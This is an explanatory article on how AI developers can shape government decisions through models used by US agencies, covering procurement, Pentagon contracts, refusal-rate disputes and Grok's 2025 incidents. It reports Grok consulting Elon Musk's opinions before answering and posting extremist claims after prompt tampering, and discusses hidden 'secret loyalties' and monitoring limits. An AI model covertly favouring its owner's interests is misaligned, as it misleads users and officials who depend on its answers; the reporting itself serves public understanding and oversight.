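# Developer influence over state decisions through government use of AI models

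## How frontier models entered government, and how a developer can shape what they say

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They answer questions, summarise documents, write prose and computer code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks. A few companies train them: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Since 2024 all five have offered their models to the United States government, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and officials now use them for research, drafting, analysis and planning. The company that trains a model, its developer, may therefore influence what officials read and write before the state makes a decision. People disagree about how large this influence is, whether a government can detect it, and whether the government might instead influence the developer.

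### From a ban on military use to a portal for three million people

OpenAI's usage policy banned the use of its models for "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, when the company removed the phrase. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), OpenAI kept a ban on developing weapons and harming people, and a spokesman said the company wanted to allow some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about AI risks with OpenAI researchers, said the new wording replaced a plain prohibition with a requirement to comply with the law. Such a requirement permits a wide range of military uses, because much of what armies do is lawful.

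Anthropic instead kept its general policy and, in June 2024, wrote exceptions into the contracts of selected agencies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, these mainly allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military moves. The bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained. In November, Meta opened Llama to US defence and security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, as Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Mobile World Live noted that Meta's ordinary terms prohibit military and espionage uses, so this too was an exception for favoured customers. By the end of that year, Claude was available on a platform cleared up to "secret" and run by the data-analysis contractor Palantir.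 Scientific American describes it as the first large language model inside classified systems, by public accounts.

Developers next introduced products made for government. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov on 28 January 2025 (*Introducing ChatGPT Gov*, 2025). In early June, Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models, which agencies were already using in classified settings (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, 2025). In July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

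Low prices were the turning point for civilian agencies. On 6 August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole federal government, announced the first AI deal in a discount programme called OneGov. The deal offered every agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for one dollar (GSA, 2025). Claude and Gemini joined the programme the same month, and GSA later added Grok at 42 cents per agency. At those prices an agency could try a model without a long procurement. In September 2026 GSA announced a 27-month successor deal with OpenAI, due to start on 1 October, under which agencies pay for what they use at half the normal rate.

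In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a single portal for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, with Gemini as its first model. It added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use ended that plan.

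### Who uses the models, and for what

The Pentagon reports the largest numbers. At a conference on 22 September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million, or one in six, used it nearly every day. He said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) reported a higher figure from a top official. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever logged in, so either one figure is out of date or the two officials were counting different things. By either figure, more than half the department has tried the portal.

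Figures on AI in civilian government mix up access and use. GSA says its AI deals have widened access for about 3.5 million federal employees. OpenAI says over a million government employees have access to ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Surveys of actual use give lower figures. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) reports Gallup's finding that in the last quarter of 2025, 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 21% used it daily or several times a week. The claim that over 60% of federal employees use AI "daily" comes from the summary of *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), but the paper's main text gives the underlying Ernst & Young result as 64% using AI daily or several times a week. Gallup's lower number covers the whole public sector, which may account for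 part of the gap.

Most of this work is paperwork, some of it important. The State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, has reached 62,000 employees, who report saving an average of two hours a week, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* dates the user figure to June 2026 and reports that StateChat is in 98% of US diplomatic posts. Much of what these employees draft is diplomatic cables, the formal reports that embassies send home; the department produced about 6,300 of them a day in 2023. Pentagon officials have used GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The Senate, which receives such reports, has approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for its own use, according to TechRadar's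 *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*.

The US government also uses frontier models for classified work. Anthropic's chief executive describes his company's defence business in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), and lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation as uses. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Mazol said the Pentagon would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

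### How a developer makes, instructs and serves a model

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly after every error. The resulting model can continue any text but has no consistent manner. In the second stage, the developer shows it examples of good answers and rewards the answers that human raters or other models score highly. This stage shapes the model's tone, how cautious it is and which requests it refuses. Some developers write a model specification, which describes how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

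Banerjee and Aarne stress that AI models are very different from ordinary software. A programmer writes the rules of a normal program line by line, whereas a model learns its behaviour from patterns in data. If a model prefers one policy to another, that preference is spread across billions of numbers, so nobody can open the file and find the line that causes it.

The weights then usually stay fixed until the developer issues a new version. But the model also receives a system prompt before the user's question. This prompt contains standing instructions, such as "answer briefly" or "do not discuss pending litigation", and the official using the model usually doesn't see it. Separate programs called filters screen questions and answers, and may block either.

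It also matters where the model's weights are held. An agency can use a service that the company runs. It can use a copy inside a commercial cloud, as with ChatGPT Gov. OpenAI calls this self-hosting, but the agency works in its own section of Microsoft's cloud, on top of a Microsoft service, and OpenAI's usage policies still apply. Or the agency can take an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and run it in its own building. Clegg mentions that IBM was bringing Llama to security agencies in data centres the agencies manage. A customer needs to hold the weights to inspect, freeze or retrain the model. Renting the cloud space where the model runs is not enough, though sales language tends to blur the two arrangements.

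### Six channels of influence

A developer can affect what an official reads in at least six ways. The last column of the table applies when the model runs on machines the government controls, with no live connection to the developer.

| Channel | Who can see it | Does it need intent? | Does it still work on the government's own computers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and model specification | The developer; outsiders see the specification, if published, and the model's behaviour | No | Yes, the weights carry it |
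| System prompts and filters | Whoever wrote or installed them, seldom the user | No | Only if the agency keeps the developer's versions |
| Usage policy | Everyone, for the public text; the two parties, for private exceptions | Someone must write the rule, but its side effects need no intent | Yes as a contract, though the developer cannot watch compliance |
| Updates, withdrawal and cut-off | The agency sees a new version number, not what changed inside | No | Weakly: the installed copy runs on, but ages |
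| Company staff inside agencies | Their colleagues | No | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | Those who planted it, and perhaps an auditor with deep access | Yes, by definition | Yes, the weights carry it |

Training is the broadest of these, and no developer can avoid it. Developers must choose the texts, decide which answers to reward and set when the model should refuse, and these choices leave some slant even when the company has no political aim. Customers can ask for a different slant. Anthropic says that it built its Claude Gov models using feedback from its government customers, and that the models refuse less when handling classified material. In that case the state influenced the developer, openly and for an ordinary practical reason.

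Changing a system prompt is faster and cheaper than training a new version of a model. A developer can rewrite a few lines of these standing instructions in an afternoon and change the answers that every user of the service receives. Government employees write such instructions too. ChatGPT Gov lets staff build and share their own customised versions of the chatbot, and Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents (assistants set up for a particular task) by the spring of 2026. An odd answer on a government system may therefore come from the developer, the contractor that installed the model, or a colleague.

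A usage policy works by contract, and its public text may not be the version that binds a given agency. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* reproduces a clause that lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities if it judges the safeguards adequate. Nothing requires the company to publish the tailored terms. The terms also change over time. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic plans national security expansion* described plans to let customers such as the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with Claude, provided a human stayed involved. So far the published changes have mostly loosened the rules, which suggests that commercial and political pressure on developers has mattered at least as much as their wish to restrain the state.

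In 2026, the question of whether a developer can switch off a model while it is in use reached the courts. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, declared in a filing that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch" in military systems. He said it can deliver an update only if the government and the cloud provider approve, and that it cannot read what military users type. In a later filing, covered in Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026), the company added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Anthropic made these claims as a litigant, and the Pentagon disputes its position. If the claims are true, Anthropic also cannot enforce its usage policy, except through refusals it has already trained into the model, because it cannot see the prompts.

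Replacing a model changes the answers even when nobody intends it to. After President Trump told agencies on 27 February 2026 to drop Anthropic's products, the State Department moved StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The new version's information ended at May 2024, while the Claude version had drawn on data from as late as June 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Diplomats therefore lost about a year of background knowledge because of a decision unrelated to the quality of their cables. Here the government withdrew the model, but a developer could force a similar switch by retiring an old version or letting a contract lapse.

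Company staff are the least technical channel. In its July 2025 announcement, the Pentagon described bringing in the companies' "talent" to help apply AI to defence problems, and OpenAI's one-dollar deal included training resources and guided learning for federal employees. Such engineers and trainers help decide which tasks go to a model, what makes a good question and what counts as a satisfactory answer. Contractors have always had some influence of this kind. There is no public evidence that AI companies have abused it, but there is also little public information about it.

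A secret loyalty is a deliberately created, undisclosed tendency of a model to advance a particular actor's interests. No one has publicly identified one in a government system. It is still a possible means of influence because, like an ordinary slant from training, it would be in the model's weights, and moving the model into a government building would not remove it.

### One memo, from question to minister

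Suppose a minister asks an AI model whether AI companies should have to submit their models to outside testing before any ministry buys them. The model's developer has a stake in the answer.

An analyst receives the question and opens the ministry's chatbot. The developer may already have influenced how she uses it, if one of its staff taught her to start by asking for a list of options. She first asks for background. The model's training largely determines which facts it gives and in what order, and a filter may withhold some. If the ministry has recently changed models, the background may be a year out of date and omit a law that a neighbouring country has just passed.

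The analyst then asks the model for options. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that when a staffer brainstorms with ChatGPT, one option has to come first. Suppose the model lists voluntary testing, then testing by an industry body, then compulsory testing. The order might reflect only how often each idea appeared in the training data. A system prompt asking for "practical, low-cost" advice could produce the same list. So could a secret loyalty, which would affect the model's answers only on questions like this one. The analyst can't tell which of the three explanations is right.

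She also wants an annex with sample attacks, to show the minister what a test would catch. The usage policy may prohibit this, or the model may refuse because the request resembles hacking. If so, the annex will have little in it and the case for testing will look weaker than it is, even though the rule was meant to stop criminals.

The analyst rewrites the draft heavily, but the foundation's essay argues that the model's first choices can still steer the final text. This is plausible, because people editing someone else's draft tend to correct the sentences and keep the structure. Her head of unit then asks the same chatbot to find weaknesses in the memo, which is a poor check because the chatbot misses the same things it missed the first time. The minister's office uses it again to cut the memo from ten pages to one. The minister reads that page and makes a decision, having also heard from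 the finance ministry, two lobbyists and a party colleague.

### An answer and a decision

In that story the developer clearly influenced an answer, because the text would have been different if other people had trained, instructed or restricted the model. Anyone with access to several models can test for this kind of influence by asking each the same question. Influence over a decision is a stronger claim, because it requires that the state did something it would not otherwise have done. To show that, an investigator would need to know who read what and have some idea of what the minister would have done if given a different text. The foundation's essay argues that even minor biases can have significant effects once officials delegate this work. It explains how this could happen but doesn't give a measured case.

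Small effects on answers are still worth taking seriously. When many analysts write from their own reading, their individual quirks partly cancel out, but a slant they all pick up from the same few models does not. That slant can shift policy overall without deciding any single case that an investigator could point to.

American oversight rules mainly cover the stronger kind of influence. Agencies must list their uses of AI each year, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 entries for 2025. Under the Biden administration, an entry needed special safeguards if the AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed the test to uses that form "the principal basis" for an outcome, and 445 entries met it. Brookings could match about a thousand entries with the previous year's list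 and found that 32 were no longer classed as needing the safeguards. In more than half of those cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. A chatbot that drafts memos would rarely meet that test, so most of the influence traced above would fall outside the narrower category. Within that category, more than 85% of the systems in use lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks.

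## The Pentagon's 2025 contracts and the models made for government

In the Pentagon's first contracts with frontier developers, announced on 14 July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI promised to build prototype AI tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". This wording became public in September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents. The news site obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government blacked out large parts, but the pages still show in some detail what the developers agreed to do.

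### What the Pentagon ordered

CDAO, the Pentagon office that made the awards, capped each agreement at $200 million, but the cap is a poor guide to actual spending. The contract database HigherGov lists OpenAI's June 2025 agreement with a potential value of only $1,999,999. The agreement is an "other transaction agreement", which lets the Pentagon order prototypes without following most of the usual procurement rules.

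OpenAI described its part of the work as improving how service members and their families get health care, sorting data on military purchases, and cyber defence. The released documents cover a wider range of uses, including logistics, military intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". Anthropic's models were the first of the four to reach classified systems. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used them under the pilot programme to analyse imagery and other intelligence data, and that US forces were using Anthropic's technology in the war against Iran. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it for "target identification". The models therefore inform decisions about which targets to strike, as well as routine office work.

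OpenAI also said in 2025 that every use under the agreement had to be consistent with its usage policies. In January 2026, the Pentagon set out to end such conditions. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), its new AI strategy rejected any usage-policy limits beyond those in statute and called for an "any lawful use" term. Such a term lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the developer's policy.

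### What company staff learn, and what they can suggest

All four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies give the Pentagon feedback on those plans and briefings on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Under its agreement, Google is to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI, brief officials on how adversaries use AI, and lead seminars on responsible use. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis or operation to find weak points in a plan.

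Any supplier of complicated equipment does much of this, but it gives company staff several ways to influence the Pentagon's choices. Staff who see the Pentagon's adoption plans know what it intends to buy, and can comment while the plans are still changing. If the company receives the Pentagon's test data, it can train its model for those tasks. Such training is intended, since the agreements call for "iterative refinement" of models for fields such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. But if officials later use the same questions to compare suppliers, a high score may only show that the model was trained on them.

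Tabletop exercises offer a different kind of opening for influence, because whoever writes the scenario largely decides what the players learn. Players will probably conclude that the Pentagon should adopt AI faster if a rival's AI planners outpace the Americans in the scenario, but that it should test more if an American model misreads a radar track. The Intercept's account does not identify who writes the scenarios.

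The companies must also forecast the risks of their own future models. The reason given in the contracts is that frontier developers have "a clear vision of the next wave" of AI. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls this a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts have so far been based on little evidence and have favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon's reason has merit, because hardly anyone outside a developer sees a model months before release. Having four rival suppliers also helps, since each has a motive to point out faults in the others' products. But none of them has much motive to tell the Pentagon that it needs less AI, so their advice on that question is likely to err in the same direction.

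OpenAI's staff have since moved closer to operations. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 extended the company's deal to classified networks and provides for its engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. These are the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that safety and alignment researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop". An engineer at a command can see which tasks officers give the model and suggest others.

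The contracts record what the companies agreed to do, so they are good evidence of access, but nobody has published minutes of a briefing or an example of a plan that changed on a company's advice. The contracts also provide for influence in the other direction, because the Pentagon's briefings are supposed to "inform development / release of technologies". Military wishes could therefore affect products that the developers sell to everyone.

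### How the government's models differ from the public ones

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, is the best documented of the government models because Anthropic sued over its later expulsion from government work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The table combines the court's account with what Anthropic has published.

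| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic's general training | Adjusted after feedback from agencies; refuses less with classified material |
| Live monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts, which Anthropic cannot see; cannot block or change anything |
| Usage policy | The general public policy | As of January 2026, allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection; banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
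| Published account of intended behaviour | Anthropic's constitution | A product announcement |

Anthropic negotiated the looser policy with the Pentagon. The company says in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it kept the two remaining bans because it had never tested Claude for those uses and did not trust it to perform them safely. The court accepted as undisputed Anthropic's claim, made earlier in the case, that it had no technical means of enforcing these bans and no direct view of what the Pentagon did with the model. That fits Amodei's answer to Bloomberg News, reported by The Intercept, that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

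The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a problem in 2025 that shows why agencies want their own versions. It was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, probably because questions about dangerous pathogens look much the same whether they come from an epidemiologist or a terrorist. Once Anthropic heard about the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

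Published specifications cover the public models much better than the government ones. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 applies to its general-access models. For Claude Gov, Anthropic has published only a list of selling points, including better handling of intelligence documents, foreign dialects and cybersecurity data, and an assurance that the models went through the same safety testing as every other Claude. It has not explained publicly how Claude Gov should rank policy options or respond to an order that may be illegal. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, but neither company appears to have published an equivalent for the models it supplies to the Pentagon. Outsiders can check public Claude's answers against the constitution, but they can't do the same for Claude Gov because they have access to neither the model nor an equivalent document.

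OpenAI describes a different arrangement for classified work. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the company says it is not giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training. It also plans to use classifiers, small models that monitor the large one and can block some of its actions, and to have employees with security clearances check on the systems. If OpenAI carries this out, it will be able to monitor the Pentagon's use as it happens, which Anthropic never could, although Anthropic insisted on the stricter contract. The public cannot confirm the details. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment, and the documents released so far on Google and xAI contain no such section.

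### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One document in the release would have required OpenAI to supply a model that rarely declines a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* identifies it as a contract modification labelled P00003, which expanded the 2025 deal. Its deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as OpenAI models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The visible text doesn't quantify "minimal" or indicate which requests the Pentagon had in mind. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003.

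OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract leaves it out. The government's account changed over several days. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the released document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested that the document might be a draft, but could not explain why the department had released it. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman added that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

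A mix-up is quite possible, since agencies do sometimes release the wrong file and OpenAI's denial is categorical. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, no page in the release is marked as a draft, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave the site the version they say is correct. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only "active" contracts. It would be true even if the parties had signed a document containing the phrase on 6 February and replaced the phrase three weeks later. The amendment of 27 February keeps the heading about mission models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. The Intercept discloses that it has a separate copyright suit against OpenAI, but its account here rests mainly on documents and on-the-record statements.

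OpenAI and The Intercept agree that the Pentagon asked for the clause. How worrying the request is depends on which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove. Khlaaf takes the phrase to mean a model with few or no safeguards. It could also describe an ordinary customer complaint. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes, so a military that plans such strikes would find it useless for that work, and Anthropic openly advertises that Claude Gov refuses less. But the wording has no visible exceptions, so a model that meets it would summarise a classified report without refusing, and might help just as readily with an unlawful order.

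### What fewer refusals change

A refusal is the most noticeable way a developer can affect an official's work. The official knows the model has declined and can rephrase the request, complain or use another tool. When a model answers fluently but leaves out the best option, nothing alerts the official to the omission.

Cutting refusals still takes real power away from the developer, because trained-in refusals are the only technical limit Anthropic keeps on Claude Gov. Without them, its limits are only written terms that depend on the customer's good faith. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) argues that company "red lines" mostly work as signals unless enforceable technical and contractual safeguards support them.

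Contract language may determine whether a developer can keep such refusals. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that both sides fought over "all lawful use" because they believed the term would legally bar a developer from building safeguards that refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. If that reading is right, OpenAI's classifiers can legally block only illegal or unsafe requests, unless the contract says otherwise. The General Services Administration has sought a similar result for civilian agencies through a ban on policy-based refusals.

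None of this removes the developer's influence on the content of answers, such as which option comes first. Lowering the refusal rate may even give the developer more to do, because the model has to be retrained, and retraining can change other behaviour along with the refusals. The disputed draft assigned that work to OpenAI. The resulting model also has far fewer users. Millions of members of the public can notice a slant in ChatGPT and complain about it, whereas only people with clearances, who have other work to do, would be able to see a slant in a mission model.

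Refusal rates are also a weak measure because a model can accept a request and then give a vague or hedged answer, which counts as compliance. To catch this, the Pentagon would have to compare the quality of a model's answers on sensitive subjects with that of its answers on neutral ones, and preferably with that of another developer's model. The Pentagon's January strategy goes beyond refusals by calling for models free of "ideological 'tuning'", but it describes the harm as interference with a model's ability to respond. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a speech that month and asked for AI that is "objectively truthful", which is a better goal but much harder to test.

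The Pentagon has argued that a developer could influence its work without being detected. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes the Pentagon's warning that Anthropic could "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during operations. The government later conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings the user cannot read. If so, the worry applies to every supplier, including those that accept all the Pentagon's terms, and a promise of fewer refusals does not reduce it.

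Holding the weights would help more, because the Pentagon could then compare a model's answers before and after retraining. DefenseScoop asked Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, about the department's comments on the 2025 awards. He wanted the department to work with the companies on how they test their models, and to say more about whether they had handed over the weights. The wording of P00003 suggests that the Pentagon depended on OpenAI to lower the refusal rate. A customer with the weights and the skill to use them could have done this itself.

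### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced further agreements to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin 2026) lists seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren's 6 July letter to Hegseth (Warren 2026) lists eight, adding Oracle. The agreements differ in substance, since some of the companies mainly supply computing power and Reflection had not yet released any model. According to TechSpot, Reflection's spokeswoman called its deal a "shared understanding", which sounds like less than a detailed contract.

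The stated purpose is again to improve decisions. Warren quotes the Pentagon's aim to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments", and Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research and engineering, who hoped for "absolute decision superiority". She complains that the department has told Congress and the public almost nothing about the terms beyond the lawful-use standard, despite earlier requests. In her letter, she asks for the full text of every agreement and for any differences between them. She also asks whether other companies got terms that the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic. She cites reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, and argues that the Pentagon was using its other suppliers to pressure the company, which would be influence by the state over a developer.

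Warren's complaint about secrecy holds up, though her letter is advocacy and she opposes the administration's war in Iran and its AI policy. A lawsuit later made some terms of OpenAI's classified deal public, but key sections were missing, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other contractors. The government cites military secrecy and corporate confidentiality for its redactions. Those are good reasons to hide what a model can do against a particular enemy, but weaker reasons to hide the limits on its use, since OpenAI has quoted its surveillance clause on its website and, Axios reported, agreed to strengthen the protections within days of signing, after a public backlash.

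Two of Warren's less prominent questions bear most directly on developer influence: how the Pentagon chooses a model for a given task, and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy and soundness of models from different providers. Officials could now run such comparisons themselves, because several suppliers' models are on the same networks. The May announcement cited usage as evidence that the Pentagon's adoption of AI was working, reporting that 1.3 million people had written tens of millions of prompts in five months.

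## Grok: a deployed model that looked up its owner's opinions

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, found that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a political question. Musk owns xAI and the social network X, where Grok also replies to posts. Changes to Grok's instructions had already led it to post extremist claims on two occasions. Days after the discovery, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract.

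### Trouble with the instructions

The first known problem with Grok's system prompt was small. In February 2025, X users noticed that an update to the prompt had stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

On 14 May, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog and one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) says this lasted a few hours. Reporters at three news outlets saw the pattern themselves, but nobody published a count of the affected replies, and X appears to have deleted many of them.

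xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did this had got around the company's review of prompt changes, as xAI admitted in a statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes. xAI restored the old prompt. It also promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved. Musk had himself accused South African leaders of pushing for such a genocide, so many people suspected that he was behind the edit. An employee trying to please him could have done the same thing, and the public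 record doesn't settle the matter.

On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, possibly as an unintended effect of the edit. The temporary prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives", and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the model may have applied this instruction to the Holocaust, which the edit was not about.

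In July xAI changed Grok's prompt openly. Over the 4 July weekend, it told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). It also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted other antisemitic messages. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (NPR, 2025) reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and said it would block hate speech before Grok could post it.

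In its apology, xAI gave a more technical explanation, blaming an update to code "upstream" of the bot. It said the update was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). In the same statement, xAI said old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). By this account, outdated instructions led the bot to copy the tone of the people it was replying to.

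The New York Times later measured how far such edits had moved Grok's politics. Its reporters asked Grok 41 questions from an opinion survey under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So a few lines of instructions can shift a model's politics on many subjects at once, but not always in the direction the owner wants. Musk complained publicly that Grok was still too "woke".

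### The searches for Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 late on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, was the first to document that it consulted Musk's opinions. He asked about Israel and the Palestinians, and 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). That figure describes one answer, and doesn't tell us how often the model behaved this way.

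The independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the result on his first attempt. He bought a subscription and asked Grok 4, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", requesting a one-word answer. The model displays a summary of its reasoning, which in this case included statements that Grok has no personal opinions and that a search might help. Grok then searched X for Musk's posts containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The summary also included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". After retrieving 10 web pages and 19 posts, Grok answered "Israel".

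The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches, ignored the one-word limit and produced a table of arguments for both sides. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, the news site TechCrunch found that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked about immigration and other disputed subjects, but not when asked about the best type of mango. In its own tests, the news agency AFP found that Grok didn't refer to Musk in most cases but did on certain questions, including whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok found that Musk's latest posts didn't mention the election, then wrote that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision".

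Several people reproduced the behaviour in these tests, but nobody published a large set of repeated questions, so the tests don't show how often it happened. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, says that a deployed frontier model was found to "systematically" consult one person's views before answering some politically sensitive queries. The description fits Grok 4, but "systematically" is a strong word, because changing two words of the question could make the behaviour disappear.

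### Influence without an instruction

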